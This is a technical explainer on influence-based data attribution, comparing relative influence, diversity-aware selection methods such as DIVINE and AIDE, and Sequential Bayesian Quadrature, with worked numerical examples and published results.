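A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance its parameters move. It divides influence by √Sᵢ, the square root of the training point's self-influence. Since influence cannot exceed √(SᵢSₜ) in size, this version ranks training points by how close they come to the largest influence their self-influence allows.

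On CIFAR10, the top-five lists under relative influence included about 26,400 different training images rather than 4,869, and the network gave their labels an average probability above 0.9. For "Vasyukov", the top names were now Gasyukov, Tsayukov and others ending in "kov".

Barshan and colleagues also checked the effects by retraining the logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 random test images, they removed the training image that a method ranked highest, retrained with the same random seed, and averaged the changes. For comparison, they did the same with the training image most similar to the test image pixel by pixel.

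| Method | Change in loss on the test image | Length of the parameter change | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence (parameter version) | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Relative influence (loss version) | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes. Relative influence kept about four fifths of the effect on the test image but had only roughly a tenth of the effect on everything else. The gap in the first column may be due to chance, since those averages have standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. For explaining a single prediction, this looks like a good tradeoff.

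Dividing by the length of the parameter change removes the information about how far each training point moves the model, which is what a reader wants from a global summary. If the target is that length itself, every point scores exactly 1. The nine-point example shows the same problem with an ordinary test loss. Its model has one parameter, which can only go up or down, so every cosine is 1 or −1 and all nine points tie in size. Averaging the sizes of the cosines over many test inputs would find training points whose direction matters across them, but a point could still score well after barely moving the model.

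Other researchers use similar corrections. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its own length before applying the inverse Hessian, which takes less computation. Sindlinger and colleagues, comparing influence methods for language models in November 2026, converted all their scores to cosines so that a few huge gradients would not dominate. The highest-scoring text in such a comparison has the best-aligned gradient, but removing it may not change the model most.

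### Outliers as a defect and as a finding

*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods of explaining predictions with training examples, including influence functions and relative influence. On photographs of dogs and fish, a few training images, usually ones with high losses, appeared repeatedly in the explanations for different predictions. Nematov and colleagues call these images class outliers, meaning examples that even a human expert would struggle to classify because they share features with another class.

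Relative influence removed most of these repeats, but it also lost information. The researchers planted rules in a set of text messages labelled as spam or not spam, such as one making every message in French spam, and confirmed that the classifier had learned them. A good explanation of a prediction covered by a rule should include training messages that follow or break that rule. With influence functions, 76 to 82 per cent of the messages in the explanations followed or broke the rule, depending on how many were shown, compared with only 20 to 30 per cent with relative influence. Messages that break a rule have high losses because they break it, so a method that discounts high losses also hides evidence of the rule.

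Barshan and colleagues object to outliers mainly on behalf of end users, arguing that a strange or misclassified training example does not inspire confidence in the model, especially when it comes up for several unrelated predictions. Confidence is a doubtful standard, because if a mislabelled image really did influence the model more than any other, leaving it out of the explanation makes the model look better than it is. Their point about relevance is harder to dismiss, since someone asking why a model called one photograph a dog learns little from a training image that would have come up for almost any photograph.

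That objection is weaker for a global summary, where the reader asked for examples that affect many predictions. But such an example shows where it pulled the model away from its usual behavior, and the reader may want to know what that usual behavior is. The survey by Poché and colleagues similarly distinguishes influential examples, which bend the decision boundary, from prototypes, another kind of global explanation, which are typical examples from the dense middle of a class. The decision boundary is the line between the inputs that a classifier puts in different classes.

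Someone cleaning a data set wants to see outliers at the top. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes training sets scraped from the web and labeled by rules of thumb or non-expert crowd workers, on budgets too small for proper checks. In such a set, a list of the points with the highest self-influence is a sensible place to start looking for wrong labels. Barshan and colleagues accept this and suggest that a data scientist may want to see both kinds of list.

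Changing what the score measures can also separate unusual inputs from strange labels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without them. It replaces the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. In the standard version, that margin depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so a wrong label doesn't raise an example's score.

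In the nine-point example, the variance of the estimated slope for a given amount of noise is proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the squares x². Removing P raises that fraction from 1/25 to 1/16, while removing A or a zero-valued point raises it only to 1/24. A ranks first by its influence on the slope but joint last by its contribution to the model's certainty, so the second ranking would not help find A's odd label.

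### Common patterns at the bottom of the ranking

The points with the smallest scores in absolute value are mostly ones that the model fits well and that resemble many others. Their gradients are small because their losses are small, and removing one changes the model little because similar points remain in the training set.

In the nine-point example, the six zero-valued points have the smallest individual effects, at about 0.08 each, but removing all six would change the slope more than removing any other single point. The slope would rise from 2 to 50/19, or about 2.63, an increase two and a half times as large as the change from removing A.

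The contrast becomes extreme with more data. Suppose there were 600 points at (1, 0) instead of six. The best slope would then be 50/619, or about 0.08, so the line would be almost flat. These are the estimated effects of removing one point:

| Point removed | Estimated change in slope |
|---|---|
| P or Q, at (3, 7) | −0.033 |
| A, at (1, 8) | −0.013 |
| One of the 600 points at (1, 0) | +0.00013 |

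The three most influential points are P, Q and A, the only three that the line fits badly. The best line for those three alone has a slope of 2.63. The scores are accurate, but a reader who saw only the top three would imagine a steep line. The real line is nearly flat because of 600 points that the list leaves out.

Hammoudeh and Lowd found a similar effect in neural networks. They trained networks on 10,000 photographs from two classes, plus a group of 150 images of a very different kind that all had the same label. The networks always gave new images of that kind the group's label, but did little better than chance on them when trained without the group. The group was therefore overwhelmingly responsible for these predictions, yet none of the standard influence methods reliably placed its members among the top five training images for such a prediction. The networks had fitted the group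 so well that its losses were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. After the researchers divided the gradients by their lengths, the top five consistently came from the group.

In language models, the clearest examples of a behaviour may not be the most influential ones either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) studies how models learn to decline unanswerable questions. It compares each training example's influence with how strongly the example matches the model's internal representation of such questions. Examples at both ends of the influence ranking matched more strongly than average, but they were not the strongest matches. The researchers then rewrote responses to encourage or discourage declining. Rewriting the influential examples affected the model more than rewriting an equal number of the strongest matches. The researchers suggest this is probably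 because many of the strongest matches already contained a suitable refusal, which left little to change.

### How concentrated influence is

A short list would still be a fair summary if a handful of training points accounted for most of what a model does. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested something close to this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, by retraining networks instead of using the influence formula. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An image's memorisation score is how much more often the networks trained on it labelled it correctly than the networks trained without it. This is self-influence measured on accuracy instead of loss.

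About 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32 per cent lowered it by about 2.6. The most memorised third of the data therefore contributes somewhat more to accuracy than a random third, but the network can do nearly as well without it.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised the model's chance of labelling a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, covering 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

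The heavily memorised images were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and rare but genuine examples. In Feldman's theory, which the experiments support, a learning algorithm often cannot distinguish a useful example of a rare kind from a useless oddity, because the training data contains only one of each. It has to memorise both to do well on the rare kinds. An automatic filter for outliers would probably have the same problem, so somebody has to look at the images. A version of the experiment that needed less computation, because it retrained only the network's last layer, failed completely to detect memorised examples. This is a reason to be cautious about influence scores calculated from the last layer alone, including those in the surname experiment.

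In an early measurement on large language models, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how millions of text passages influenced individual responses by models with up to 52 billion parameters. High scores were rare and varied widely. The tail of the distribution roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the response. These percentages leave out negative scores, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that they understated the concentration.

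Even so, 1 per cent of five million passages is 50,000, too many to read. The individual effects were also small. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight responses that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model had a passage with a score that high, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many passages together.

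Which passages rank highest depends partly on the approximation used to compute influence. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 documents by their influence on the responses of a language model with about a billion parameters, then again by a search-engine formula that counts shared words. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11 per cent of their documents, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. When influence was computed from gradients alone, without the Hessian, the overlap fell to 1 per cent. Grosse and colleagues had likewise seen no noticeable connection between a response and the passages that a gradient-only calculation ranked highest. A plausible reason is that this calculation does nothing to limit the scores of passages with the largest gradients.

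These measurements concern particular responses. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, instead measure a passage's effect on the whole model. They ask how much closer each training step brings the parameters to their final values θ̂. If a step changes the parameters from θₜ by an amount Δ, the squared distance to θ̂ falls by

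2Δᵀ(θ̂ − θₜ) − ‖Δ‖²

The first term is large when the step points towards the final model. The second penalizes long steps. The researchers divide the result among the passages used in that step. A mislabelled or garbled example, whose large gradient gives it a high self-influence, tends to lose credit here.

The researchers applied the measure to 18 versions of Pythia, a family of openly published language models, using copies of each model saved at different stages of training. In the version with 1.4 billion parameters, hardly any sampled passages pushed the model away from its final state in the first half of training, but 8 to 10 per cent did near the end. When the researchers sorted passages into five equal groups by difficulty, the hardest group supplied at most about 25 per cent of the total contribution and the easiest never much less than 15 per cent. The scores were rescaled, so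 the exact shares mean little, but there is no sign that any one level of difficulty supplied most of the total. Passages about science and technology became more common among the top scorers later in training.

Unlike a leave-one-out score, this measure counts how far a passage moved the model when the model trained on it, even if thousands of similar passages would have moved it the same way.

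## Choosing influential points that differ from one another

The top points in an influence ranking can be redundant, as P and its copy Q are among the nine points. A program can easily skip exact copies, but to skip near-copies it needs a measure of how similar two training points are and a rule for how much influence to give up for variety.

Bhatt and colleagues designed a method called DIVINE, from "diverse" and "influential", which selects a set of training points that have high influence scores and also differ from one another. Another method, such as influence functions or Data Shapley, computes the scores beforehand.

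### Adding a reward for diversity

DIVINE looks for the set S of m training points with the highest value of

I(S) + γ R(S)

I(S) is the sum of the influence scores of the points in S. R(S) measures the diversity of S and is unrelated to the average loss R(θ). The number γ sets how much influence a unit of diversity is worth. If γ is zero, the method returns the top m points of the ranking.

Measuring diversity requires a measure of similarity, sim(u, v), between any two points u and v. Bhatt and colleagues use a radial basis function, which equals 1 when u and v are identical and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart. They offer three ways to turn these similarities into a diversity score.

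Their main choice is sum-redundancy:

R(S) = κ − Σ sim(u, v), summed over all u and v in S

Sum-redundancy penalises similarity between the chosen points. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and also includes each point's similarity to itself. The constant κ is the same sum over the whole training set. It keeps the result from going negative and doesn't affect which set is chosen. Because sum-redundancy compares the chosen points only with each other, a set can score well without resembling the rest of the data.

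Facility location takes the rest of the data into account:

R(S) = Σ max sim(u, v), summed over all training points u, with the maximum taken over v in S

The facility location function is named after problems such as deciding where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It adds up each training point's similarity to its closest chosen point, so the score is high when every training point is similar to at least one chosen point. Choosing a copy of a point already chosen adds nothing to the score, so the function discourages repetition without an explicit penalty.

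The last option uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical measure of how different two samples are:

R(S) = (2/(n|S|)) Σ sim(u, v) − (1/|S|²) Σ sim(v, w)

Here n is the number of training points and |S| the number of chosen ones. The first sum pairs every training point u with every chosen point v, and the second pairs the chosen points with each other. A set scores well if its points resemble the training data on average but differ from one another. When γ is very large, influence stops mattering and the method returns prototypes, chosen without reference to the model.

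### Building the set one point at a time

A training set of a million points contains more than 10⁵³ possible sets of ten, so no program can try them all. DIVINE uses greedy selection instead. It scores every training point once and starts with an empty set. It then works out how much the objective would rise if it added each remaining point, adds the point with the largest gain, and repeats this until it has m points. It never takes a point back. For large data sets, Bhatt and colleagues suggest checking only a random sample of candidates at each step. (In their printed pseudocode the diversity term leaves out the candidate point. This must be a slip, since diversity would then have no effect on the choice.)

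For the nine-point example, let the score be self-influence and let the similarity be exp(−d²/10), where d is the distance between two points on the graph. This distance counts labels as well as inputs. P and Q have a similarity of 1, and A has a similarity of 0.61 to each of them. The zero-valued points are far from the other three, with similarities of 0.005 or less. Under sum-redundancy, adding point i changes the objective by

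Sᵢ − γ [1 + 2 × (total similarity of i to the points already chosen)]

The 1 is the point's similarity to itself, and the 2 is there because each pair counts in both orders.

With γ = 0 the gains are just the scores, 1.44, 0.36 and 0.36, and the three chosen points are A, P and Q. With γ = 0.1 the gains are:

| Step | A | P or Q | A zero-valued point | Point added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.340 | 0.260 | 0.060 | A |
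| 2 | already chosen | 0.139 | 0.060 | P |
| 3 | already chosen | −0.061 | 0.059 | A zero-valued point |

P loses some of its gain at step 2 because it lies fairly close to A. At step 3, P's copy Q loses much more, and a zero-valued point fills the last place in the set. The set now includes one point of each kind.

It still doesn't show that the zero-valued point represents six training points, including itself, or 600 in the larger version of the example. Facility location does take these counts into account. With the same γ, it also picks A first, but it picks a zero-valued point second, with a gain of 0.76 compared with 0.44 for P, because that point covers six training points at once. The reader sees the same three points either way, so it would be more informative to print the number of training points closest to each chosen one.

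### Choosing how much influence to give up

The right γ depends on the units of the influence scores and on the diversity term. In the nine-point example, sum-redundancy replaces Q with a zero-valued point once γ passes about 0.06, while MMD does so at about 0.3. For a classifier of clothing photographs, Bhatt and colleagues chose a γ of 30,000. Because a suitable value is hard to guess in advance, they suggest trying values from 0.0001 to 100,000 and choosing among the resulting sets by one of two rules.

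One rule for choosing γ limits the loss of influence, for example to 10 per cent of what the top m points would have. The other, which is the software's default, chooses the γ that gives the largest average distance between pairs of chosen points. In the nine-point example both rules lead to the same set. Replacing Q with a zero-valued point lowers the total score from 2.16 to 1.96, a loss of about 9 per cent, and raises the average distance from 1.5 to 5.8.

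The budget is easier to justify to a reader, who can be told how much influence was given up for variety. Maximising distance puts no limit on that loss, and it favours points at the edges of the data because those are the furthest apart. Bhatt and colleagues recommend showing at most five points in an explanation, so a single strange example takes up at least a fifth of the summary.

### What the diverse sets contained

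Bhatt and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two inputs. They drew 2,000 points from two clusters, one for each class, then added 50 points from one of the classes in a separate cluster at the top left. The five points with the most influence on a logistic regression all lay in one small region, and so did the top five by Data Shapley. Neither set of five included any of the 50 added points.

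As γ increased, the chosen points spread out, and at first diversity rose a lot with little loss of influence. Without a diversity term, the lists became more repetitive as they grew from five points to 20. The results also depended on which diversity term was used. Facility location picked points near the centres of the main clusters, but it also picked three close together at the top right. MMD avoided such repeats but missed the small cluster entirely. This is to be expected when the chosen set has to resemble the data on average, because the small cluster contains only 2.4 per cent of the points, while a single point makes up 20 per cent of a list of five.

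A more revealing test used records of about 22,000 law students. The model used a student's sex, undergraduate grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to predict whether the student would pass the first year. The researchers ranked the training points by how much each one widened the model's fairness gap between men and women. The top eight were seven men and one woman, all of whom had passed despite LSAT scores of 26 or less out of 48. Adding sum-redundancy kept three of these students and replaced the other five with women who had excellent grades and LSAT scores between 29 and 45 but had failed.

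An investigator who saw only the ranking would have suspected that the unfairness came from weak applicants who did well. The diverse list adds strong applicants who did badly, a second pattern to investigate. Bhatt and colleagues also divided the students into clusters and counted how many points from the top of each list were needed to include at least one student from every cluster. DIVINE needed fewer points than the influence ranking.

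For images, Bhatt and colleagues trained a neural network on FashionMNIST, a collection of small photographs of clothing. The four most influential images looked alike. DIVINE's four were more varied, and the researchers report 50 per cent more diversity for 10 per cent less influence. The diversity figure is harder to interpret than the influence figure. Diversity here means sum-redundancy, which the method maximises, so an increase was expected. The percentage also can't refer to the formula as printed. The constant κ is at least as large as the number of training points, while the penalty for four points can't exceed 16. No choice of four images could change the total by half, so the researchers must have rescaled it.

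Another experiment measured something the method had not optimised. A logistic regression trained on 13,007 examples to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens reached 99.72 per cent accuracy on test images. The researchers used each selection method to choose 100 training images, then trained a new model on only those.

| How the 100 images were chosen | Test accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
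| Influence alone | 48.19% |
| Influence and facility location | 48.75% |
| Influence and MMD | 65.00% |
| Influence and sum-redundancy | 99.44% |

An accuracy of 48 per cent is about what a model would get by giving every image the same label. The most influential images were nearly all sevens, so a model trained on them would probably label almost everything a seven. Sum-redundancy fixed this completely, while facility location hardly helped. However, the experiment didn't test a model trained on 100 randomly chosen images. Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, so that model would probably have done well too. The experiment shows that the most influential images are a very poor sample of the data, but it doesn't show that combining influence with diversity works better than ignoring influence.

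### Removing the points that widen a fairness gap

Bhatt and colleagues also used the selected points to repair models. They scored each training point by its effect on the fairness gap, reversed the signs so that harmful points scored highest, removed points in batches of 5 per cent, and retrained. The most striking result came from COMPAS, a data set used to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. Removing 10 per cent of the training points reduced the gap between racial groups by almost 70 per cent and accuracy by only 2 per cent. Both figures were measured on the training data, and the influence scores did not include the diversity term.

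The evidence for choosing diverse points comes from a separate comparison on held-out data, in which the researchers scored the points on a validation set and measured the gap on a test set. On all four data sets, removing DIVINE's points worked better than removing points chosen at random, by influence alone, or by diversity alone.

On the law school data, the model performed poorly when it was retrained after removing the first batch chosen by influence alone, which was 80 per cent women. DIVINE's first batch was 50 per cent women, close to their 45 per cent share of the data. But influence functions had marked only 72 students as harmful to fairness, and a batch of 5 per cent contains about 760, so most of the students in the batch chosen by influence were not harmful by the method's own scores. Once the harmful points run out, removing a batch that resembles the whole data set does less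 damage than removing a lopsided one, and this may explain most of the diversity term's benefit here.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection can miss the best set because it never reconsiders a choice. Bhatt and colleagues state that its result always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. This guarantee comes from a 1978 theorem that applies only to objectives with two properties. Lin and Bilmes (2011) set out both properties in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, where they use an objective like DIVINE's for the similar task of choosing sentences that summarise a collection of documents.

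The objective must be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If a set S is contained in a larger set T, adding a new point v must help S at least as much as it helps T:

F(S ∪ {v}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {v}) − F(T)

Sum-redundancy satisfies this, because the larger set contains more points for v to resemble. Adding up influence scores satisfies it too, since each score stays the same whatever else is in the set.

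The objective must also be monotone, meaning that adding a point never lowers it. Sum-redundancy is not monotone. In the nine-point example with γ = 0.1, if the method has to choose a fourth point after A, P and a zero-valued point, the best remaining candidate is Q, and adding it lowers the objective by 0.062. Lin and Bilmes warn that redundancy penalties usually make an objective non-monotone, and that the guarantee needs both properties.

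A small enough γ makes the objective monotone, but may also make the diversity term useless. Among the nine points, a third zero-valued point is worth adding to the first two only if γ is 0.032 or less. At 0.032, the method still selects A, P and Q.

Greedy selection can still choose good sets without the guarantee. It finds the best set of three in the nine-point example, and Lin and Bilmes had argued earlier that it usually performs well on a similar objective with a redundancy penalty, under certain assumptions about the similarities. If no influence score is negative, DIVINE users who want the guarantee can switch to facility location, which is monotone. However, scores based on validation loss are often negative.

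Lin and Bilmes avoid the problem by rewarding variety instead of penalising repetition. They divide the items into clusters, add up the value of the chosen items in each cluster, take the square root of each total, and add the results. A second item from the same cluster therefore adds less than it would on its own, but never a negative amount. Suppose that, among the nine points, A forms one cluster, P and Q a second, and the zero-valued points a third. With self-influence as the value, A adds 1.2, P adds 0.6, and a first zero-valued point adds 0.4. After P, Q would add only √0.72 − 0.6, or about 0.25. The method therefore picks A, P and a zero-valued point without needing γ, but someone has to choose the clusters.

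### What counts as similar

DIVINE measures diversity across the feature space, so it treats two training points as similar if their inputs are similar, which can cause problems when their labels differ. In the worked example, A and the zero-valued points all have the input x = 1, but A has a label of 8 and the others have labels of 0. If similarity depended only on x, A and a zero-valued point would count as identical. After choosing A and P, the method would then penalize Q and a zero-valued point equally, and it would choose Q because Q has a higher influence score. No value of γ would put a zero-valued point on the list.

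Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of how different they are when the data is complicated. Moving a shirt a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values without changing what the photograph shows. Bhatt and colleagues concede that average distance between inputs might not mean much for FashionMNIST, though they still find it useful for setting γ.

The alternative is to call two points similar if they affect the model in similar ways. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses this definition to choose examples that teach a language model to follow instructions. It adds up the chosen examples' influence on a target task and subtracts a penalty for each pair whose gradients would update the model in similar ways. Its objective has the same form as DIVINE's and, according to the paper, isn't monotone.

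*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty from the model itself. It adds a second-order term to the usual first-order score, which gives each pair of training points a number measuring how much their effects on the target overlap. When the task is to choose examples to add to a training set, this number acts as a redundancy penalty, with no γ to set.

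In logistic regression, two examples with similar inputs overlap if they have the same label and complement each other if their labels differ. A penalty based only on inputs would treat both kinds of pair as equally redundant. Yet two nearly identical emails, one labelled spam and the other not, may be the most informative pair in a summary of a spam filter, because they show where the filter has to separate spam from other email.

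Measuring similarity by effect also has a drawback. The nine-point model has a single parameter, so every training point pulls the slope either up or down. If the penalty depends only on the direction of the pull, then once A is on the list, P is as redundant as another copy of A would be. But P and A are very different data, and a reader of the summary would want to know that. A penalty based on inputs helps show what kinds of data were influential, while one based on gradients helps show the different ways the data pulled the model.

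### A varied list of outliers

None of the diversity terms removes outliers. With sum-redundancy, the first point chosen is always the one with the highest influence score, whatever the value of γ, because no points have been chosen yet to compare it with. It is chosen even if it is a mislabelled image. Points with unusual inputs also have an advantage in later choices, since they lie far from everything else and receive almost no penalty.

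Bhatt and colleagues accept that their method will return a diverse set of outliers if outliers really are influential, which the constraint that Barshan and colleagues place on movement of the whole model would not permit. Bhatt and colleagues aim to stop the same region of the data from appearing repeatedly, and they treat unusual points as a separate problem. The law school list fits the description of a diverse set of outliers. The weak applicants who passed and the strong ones who failed are both exceptions to the pattern that most students presumably follow, and no typical student appears on either list.

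Schoenegger and Roth consider this a flaw in selecting for diversity. Whether it is a flaw in a global summary depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model treats ordinary inputs needs facility location or MMD, which at least compare the chosen points with the rest of the data.

### Adding up scores that depend on each other

DIVINE adds up the influence scores of the chosen points, which ignores any interaction between them. The diversity term doesn't correct for this, because it penalizes a set whose points look alike, whether or not their effects overlap.

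Bhatt and colleagues defend the assumption that the scores of individual points can be added to give the influence of a set. Data Shapley values are additive by construction. For influence functions, they compared summed scores with how removing whole sets changed the fairness gap. The sums were accurate at every set size they tried on the law school data, but only for small sets on census data. Since explanations should be short, they consider the assumption acceptable. They also suggest recalculating all the scores after choosing each point, and report that this gives similar results.

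One of their experiments suggests that recalculating scores can matter a great deal. Influence functions marked 598 training points in COMPAS as harmful to fairness. In another run, the researchers repeatedly removed the most harmful point and recalculated the scores, and no harmful points were left after two removals. The two counts may not be directly comparable, because the second run scored points on validation data. Still, it would be unwise to treat the 598 points as separate causes of unfairness.

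### Combining influence with relevance and coverage

Later methods have kept the idea of trading influence against variety and changed what else goes into the objective. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, designed theirs to explain single predictions. For each set of examples, it maximises

Σ (α × size of influence + β × similarity to the input being explained) + γ × diversity

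AIDE defines diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. It measures similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of two inputs instead of their pixels or words. It considers only examples with unusually strong influence, then builds each set greedily, as DIVINE does.

The similarity term lets AIDE handle outliers differently. A strange training example that influences every prediction usually looks nothing like the input being explained, so it scores poorly. If the input is strange too, AIDE can still select similar outliers. Nematov and colleagues tested this with planted labelling rules for text messages, as in their study of class outliers. One rule labelled as spam most short messages that contained a question mark. When a prediction was covered by that rule, 88 per cent of AIDE's supporting examples followed it, compared with 52 per cent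 for ordinary influence functions. For a rule about French messages, the figures were 99 and 93 per cent.

AIDE also produces variety by sorting examples into four groups before it selects any, based on whether an example supports or opposes the prediction and whether its label matches the predicted class. In one test, an image classifier mistook a fish for a dog. The training images labelled "dog" that supported the mistake all included people, as did the images labelled "fish" that opposed it. The images that supported the mistake even though they were labelled "fish" had no people in them. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate people with dogs, and they found other misclassified test photographs of fish with people in them. The groups made this clue easier to see, though a single list of the most influential images might also have contained it.

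Most of this doesn't carry over to a whole model. A global summary has no input for the examples to resemble, and without a term for that resemblance the objective is much like DIVINE's. The diversity weight also made little difference to AIDE's explanations as long as it wasn't zero, partly because the program had a separate rule against choosing near-identical examples. The groups are easier to adapt, since a global summary could list points that lower the average test loss separately from points that raise it, and sort each list by label.

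Schoenegger and Roth combine influence with facility location for language models, measuring similarity between the examples' gradients. They give each training example a cost c, which is 1 for the most influential candidate and 100 for the least. At each step their method picks the example with the largest value of

(gain in coverage + 1)^λ / c^(1 − λ)

With λ = 0 this reproduces the influence ranking, and with λ = 1 only coverage counts. Because the two parts are multiplied rather than added, λ always runs from 0 to 1, which avoids a search through values from 0.0001 to 100,000. In one example where five training documents were selected, the influence ranking included several with very similar prompts. Only two of these remained at λ = 0.25, and one at λ = 0.5.

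The method chooses only from the 100 most influential examples. This saves computation and keeps irrelevant documents out of an explanation of one response. But it would often leave ordinary examples, like the zero-valued points, out of a summary of a whole model, because the method can't select examples for coverage once the ranking has excluded them.

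## Choosing points that stand in for the model's behaviour on many inputs

DIVINE requires the user to choose a similarity measure and a value for γ, whereas Khanna and colleagues derive both the similarity and the penalty for repetition from the trained model. For a given set of predictions, they look for a few training points whose gradients, suitably weighted, add up to the average gradient of those predictions. This penalizes repetition because a copy of a point already chosen adds nothing new to the sum.

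### Similarity between gradients

The method measures similarity with a Fisher kernel. Two points are similar under this kernel if small changes to the model's parameters would raise or lower their losses together:

K(i, j) = gᵢᵀ F⁻¹ gⱼ

F is the Fisher information matrix, used here in place of the Hessian H. If we rescale each gradient to uᵢ = F^(−1/2) gᵢ, the kernel becomes the dot product of uᵢ and uⱼ. We can then picture each point as an arrow whose squared length, K(i, i), is n times the point's self-influence, computed with F instead of H.

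In the nine-point example, F equals H, and A has a similarity of 6.48 to P but −4.32 to each zero-valued point. A has the same input as the zero-valued points, but it pulls the line up while they pull it down. Khanna and colleagues show something similar with 1,200 artificial points in a square, each labelled red or green. By ordinary distance, the 40 points most similar to a chosen green point are those around it. Similarity under the Fisher kernel of a trained logistic regression also depends on the labels and the direction of each point's gradient.

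Similar inputs can have dissimilar gradients in language models too. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2-7B and found that the similarity of the model's numerical representations of two sentences was a poor predictor of the similarity of their gradients.

Some users of Fisher kernels leave out F and compare the raw gradients, which takes less computation. Khanna and colleagues kept F because they found that leaving it out changed their results considerably.

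### Sequential Bayesian Quadrature

The next step is to compare each training point with the test points t₁, …, tₘ and average the similarities:

zᵢ = (1/m) [K(i, t₁) + … + K(i, tₘ)] = uᵢᵀū

Here ū is the average of the test points' rescaled gradients. zᵢ is the influence score of point i on the average test loss, apart from the factor of n and the use of F. Sorting the training points by z would therefore reproduce the ordinary ranking, with all its copies.

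Bayesian quadrature is a technique for estimating the average of a function from its values at a few places. It assumes that similar points have similar values, and it gives each chosen point a weight that makes the expected error as small as possible. Someone estimating a country's average temperature from ten weather stations would not put two of them side by side, and the same logic applies here. For a chosen set S, the expected squared error is

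‖ū‖² − z_Sᵀ K_SS⁻¹ z_S

The vector z_S contains the z values of the chosen points, and the matrix K_SS contains their pairwise similarities. Since ‖ū‖² doesn't depend on S, the best set has the largest z_Sᵀ K_SS⁻¹ z_S. This objective favours points that resemble the test set, because they have large z values, and the inverse of K_SS discounts points that resemble each other.

Sequential Bayesian Quadrature (SBQ) builds the set greedily, as DIVINE does, but with this objective. Huszár and Duvenaud (2012) showed in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* that SBQ is a weighted version of kernel herding, an earlier method for choosing a sample that summarises a distribution.

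### What the objective measures

The objective also has a geometric meaning that is easier to work with. Put the rescaled gradients of the chosen points side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Then z_S = Uᵀū and K_SS = UᵀU, so the objective is

ūᵀ U (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ ū

The matrix between the two copies of ū projects a vector onto the space of all weighted sums of the chosen gradients. The objective is therefore the squared length of ū's projection, and summing the chosen gradients with weights K_SS⁻¹z_S gives that projection.

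Suppose three candidates have rescaled gradients (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the test set's average is (1, 1). The z values are 2, 2 and 1, so a list of the top two contains both copies of (2, 0). Weighted sums of these can get no closer to (1, 1) than (1, 0), which captures half of the average's squared length (1 out of 2). SBQ would select (0, 1) and one copy of (2, 0), with weights of 1 and ½, and their weighted sum equals the average exactly.

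Adding an exact copy of a chosen point never raises the score, but adding a near-copy can. If the second candidate is changed to (2, 0.01), it and (2, 0) together get the maximum score, because 100 × (2, 0.01) − 99.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 1). A pair that includes (0, 1) scores the same, although a reader would see the first pair as two almost identical training points. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of K_SS, which penalises very large weights. With a constant of 0.1, the near-copies score about 0.99 and the varied pair scores 1.88.

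Near-copies also weaken the guarantee for greedy selection. The objective never falls when a point joins the set, but it doesn't have diminishing returns. If the target is (0, 1), the gradient (1, 1) captures half of it alone, but captures all of it once (1, 0) is in the set. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Khanna and colleagues prove instead that greedy selection comes within a fraction ε of what the best r points achieve if it may choose at least

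k = (M/m) r log(1/ε)

points. M and m here are the largest and smallest eigenvalues that the kernel matrix has on small groups of training points. In the ideal case M/m is 1, and 15 greedily chosen points come within 5 per cent of the best five. If M/m is 100, the guarantee needs about 1,500. Near-copies push m towards zero, and with exact copies in the data the bound may promise nothing at all.

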